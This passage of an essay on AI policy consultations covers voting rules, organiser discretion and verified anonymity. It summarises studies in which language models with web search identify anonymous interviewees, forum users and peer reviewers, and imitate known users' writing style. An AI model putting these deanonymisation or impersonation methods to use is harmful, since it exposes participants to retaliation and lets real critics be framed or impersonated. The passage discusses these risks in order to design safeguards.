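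The voting rule also matters, because the 80 per cent threshold there allowed anyone who won over just six members to block a recommendation. Such a threshold favours a company that would prefer no new rules on AI over a campaign group that wants them. Under a simple majority, blocking a proposal would take 15 members, but the recommendations that passed would have weaker support.

### What the organisers control

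Hiding participants' names from outsiders doesn't restrain the people running a process and can give them more freedom. They choose the questions, invite the panel and decide how to summarise the answers. The MIT and Queensland team, for example, recruited partly from volunteers. In another process, moderators removed statements before Americans voted on principles for Anthropic's chatbot. Neither team appears to have done anything improper, but readers have to take more on trust when they can't ask participants what happened.

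When a minority of experts give very high probabilities of catastrophe, the mean can be several times the median. An organiser can therefore report the mean to alarm ministers or the median to calm them, without writing anything false.

Publishing the raw answers without names fixes this problem. Readers can calculate both averages, try a different definition of consensus, or leave out a group of participants to see how much the result depends on them.

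Raw answers can't show how people would have answered a question nobody asked, or what uninvited experts think. They also leave out any statement a moderator deleted before the vote. Organisers would have to publish the deleted statements with the reasons for deleting them, and say how many people they invited, from where, and how many refused.

Participants who know each other can also complain together, as the Snohomish County members with environmental concerns did. A Delphi panellist whose objection is left out of the summary can write to the organisers, but can't find out whether other panellists' objections were left out too.

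Giving each panellist a private code for finding their own answers in the published data would let them check that nobody had altered or dropped those answers. However, they could also use the code to prove to an employer, or to someone paying for their vote, how they answered. If panellists face that sort of pressure, it is better to have an outside auditor compare the original answers with the published ones than to issue codes.

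### Working out who wrote an unsigned text

Publishing comments and interviews in full also makes it easier to identify the people behind them. In December 2025 Anthropic released transcripts of 1,250 interviews about AI at work, conducted by an AI interviewer, with some details redacted. Within a day, a researcher at Northeastern University told Anthropic that she had identified some of the scientists interviewed.

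*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) focused on the 125 interviews with scientists. In 24 of them, the scientist discussed at least one published work, and a language model with web search found the work in six of these. When it was a single-author thesis, it identified the scientist for certain. A jointly written paper narrowed the possibilities to a few people. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. In several cases, no single answer identified the scientist, but the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out details that together were enough.

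Some scientists had admitted doubts about their own technical skills or criticised colleagues. Being recognised could embarrass them, and Li adds that some might turn out to have broken an employer's or a journal's rules on AI.

Participants may have misunderstood what Anthropic was promising. The script for a separate group, drawn from the general workforce, included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to let it release their raw transcripts, and had been told not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions a courtesy and not a privacy safeguard. The promise and the reply can both be true, since a company can avoid naming participants and still publish enough for a stranger to identify them.

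In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), a team including researchers at ETH Zurich and Anthropic, tried a different system on interviews from the same set, with 33 scientists who had talked about past research. The system suggested a name for 11 of them. The team judged nine of those names to be right, though they had no official list to check against.

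They also tested the system on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. After the team removed the links and other direct identifiers, the system correctly named 226 users and misidentified 25. These users had made no effort to hide, so they were probably easier to find than someone who wants to stay anonymous. In a harder test, the team tried to match the accounts of people who discussed films in different Reddit communities. When set to be right 99 per cent of the time, their method found only 2.8 per cent of the matches.

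The most worrying result for AI policy is that a model can often identify AI researchers, the people organisers most often invite to expert panels, from a single peer review. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used 15,136 reviews from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been published, so no model could have memorised them. Given one review at a time, with no web search or list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person 55 per cent of the time.

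| Study | What the model received | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Interviews with 24 scientists, and web search | 6 (25%) |
| Lermen and colleagues | Interviews with 33 scientists, and web search | 9 (27%) |
| Lermen and colleagues | Edited profiles of 338 forum users, and web search | 226 (67%) |
| Desai and colleagues | One unpublished peer review at a time | 55% of 15,136 |
| Desai and colleagues | One recent Reddit comment at a time | 31% of 1,258 |

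The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the teams used different models and some people were much easier to identify than others. Desai and colleagues found that success depended mainly on how much of a person's writing the model had seen. They gave Fable 5.2 each reviewer's name and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person. It identified the author of 76 per cent of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and none by people it rated as completely unfamiliar.

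For now, anonymity therefore protects a doctoral student with two papers better than a famous professor. This is partly fortunate, because the student usually has more to fear from being identified. But panellists could use a model to identify the professor's comments, which would bring back the status effect that the Delphi method is meant to remove.

Authors unknown to a model may not stay anonymous for long. Fable 5.2 identified nearly twice as many Reddit comments as a model the same company had released less than two months earlier. When the researchers let it reason for as long as possible, it also identified about 8 per cent of the accounts it had labelled unknown, up from none.

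The models' stated confidence is also a fairly good guide to whether their answers are correct. On recently published texts, Fable 5.2 reported at least 25 per cent confidence in a quarter of its answers, and 87 per cent of those were correct. If a panel of 100 experts were equally easy to recognise, someone who trusted only these answers would put names to 25 experts' contributions, 22 of them correctly, and would blame the wrong person for the other three.

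### What organisers can still promise

Delphi comments are often shorter than peer reviews, and Desai and colleagues found that longer texts were easier to attribute. A probability alone reveals far less about who wrote it than a paragraph of reasoning does. On the other hand, Desai's team attributed texts without a short list of candidates, and a Delphi report that names most of its panellists, as the MIT and Queensland team's does, gives an investigator such a list.

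Rewriting comments before publishing them makes their authors harder to identify, but doesn't protect them enough. On a smaller set of donated reviews, an AI paraphrase cut two other models' success at identifying the reviewer from about 41 per cent to 15. Paraphrasing research papers made much less difference because the ideas remained recognisable. For a set of recent papers, one model could name an author 12 per cent of the time from five topic keywords, 53 per cent from the title and abstract, and 76 per cent from the full text. Rewording won't hide an expert who is known for a particular argument about AI. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) likewise finds that scientific texts contain signs of authorship that language models can reliably detect but human reviewers can't.

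Paraphrasing also gives organisers more control over what readers see. Panellists who see only reworded comments can't check a summary against the originals, which the MIT and Queensland panellists were able to do. Having each author approve the new wording would be a reasonable compromise.

Publishing comments and ratings in separate files would also help. If a comment appears beside the same person's answers to 24 other questions, anyone who recognises the author learns all those answers too. With separate files, they would learn only who wrote the comment. However, readers could no longer check whether the people who made a certain argument also gave higher probabilities.

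Organisers can promise not to reveal who said what, to limit who sees the original answers, and to delete the list that links names to answers, but they can't honestly promise that nobody will ever identify a participant. They should say so plainly when inviting an AI company's employee, and ask separately for permission to publish written comments. Some people will then be less candid, writing less or leaving out the most useful details, but employees who take part will know the risk.

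A model's guess about who wrote a comment is not proof. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of Reddit users it knew well and had recognised from their real comments. For 45 per cent of these users, the model attributed at least one of the imitations to the person being imitated. Someone could use a model in the same way to submit a comment that seems to come from a well-known critic of AI, and an employer who relied on a model's guess could punish the wrong employee.

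### Checking that people are real without naming them

Verified anonymity is meant to keep out fake participants without attaching names to answers. Organisers have several ways of arranging it.

The simplest safeguard is to invite people by lottery. Taiwan's digital ministry sent invitations by text message, so nobody could join just by opening an account. Suppose a government texts one phone number in a hundred, chosen at random, and a campaign secretly controls 500 numbers. The campaign should expect five invitations. If it replied to all five, and about four people replied for every place, as in Taiwan, it would get about one place. The teenager who sent the FCC 7.7 million comments could have done very little damage under this rule.

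A low response rate weakens a lottery's protection against manipulation. Fewer than one in a hundred people invited in Taiwan replied, whereas a campaign would answer every invitation it received. Its share of the replies could be more than a hundred times its share of the invitations. Reminders, payment and help with childcare would bring in more real people, making a lottery more representative and harder to manipulate.

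An independent organisation can also check identities. It might look at participants' documents, give each participant a code, and pass only the codes to the organisers, who collect the answers, so that neither group has both the names and the answers. The Singapore Delphi study did something similar on a small scale by having one team member handle the invitations. The organisers of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter printed employees' signatures as anonymous but still listed their employers.

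This works only as long as the two lists stay separate. If the checker and the organisers compare their records, by choice or under a court order, they can link every answer to a name. A dishonest checker could also hand out, say, 50 codes to participants who don't exist, and anonymity would make them hard to spot. An auditor could reduce this risk by picking some codes at random and asking to meet the people who hold them, without learning how they answered.

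Personhood credentials are meant to do the same job for large online platforms. An issuer checks once that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then stores a digital one on their phone. When the person joins a consultation, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also generates a code that stays the same throughout that consultation but is different for every other. The organisers can therefore reject a second registration but can't link the person's answers to their activity elsewhere. The code would also give participants the kind of lasting pseudonym that Moore recommends. Schroeder and colleagues include privacy-preserving verification among their proposed remedies.

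The best-known attempt is World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which scans people's irises to stop anyone registering twice. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to temporarily stop collecting data there. Many people are reluctant to give a company a scan of their eyes, and those who most distrust AI companies are presumably the most reluctant. A consultation on AI that accepted only this credential would lose many of the critics it ought to hear from.

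Other checks exclude different people. Text-message checks exclude people without a phone, letters exclude people without a fixed address, and document checks exclude migrants without papers, who could be among those most affected by uses of AI such as facial recognition. Organisers could offer a choice of checks, or have a local charity vouch for people who can't pass any of them, but each added option makes it easier for fake participants to get in.

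A credential also doesn't show that the person who registered is the one who answers. The trade in worker identification numbers suggests that some people would sell or rent their credentials, and a genuine participant can still paste a chatbot's answers into the form. A 40-person assembly can avoid most of this by meeting in person. For a consultation of 40,000, organisers could interview a random sample of participants by video about their answers, though this would reveal some participants' identities to the interviewer.
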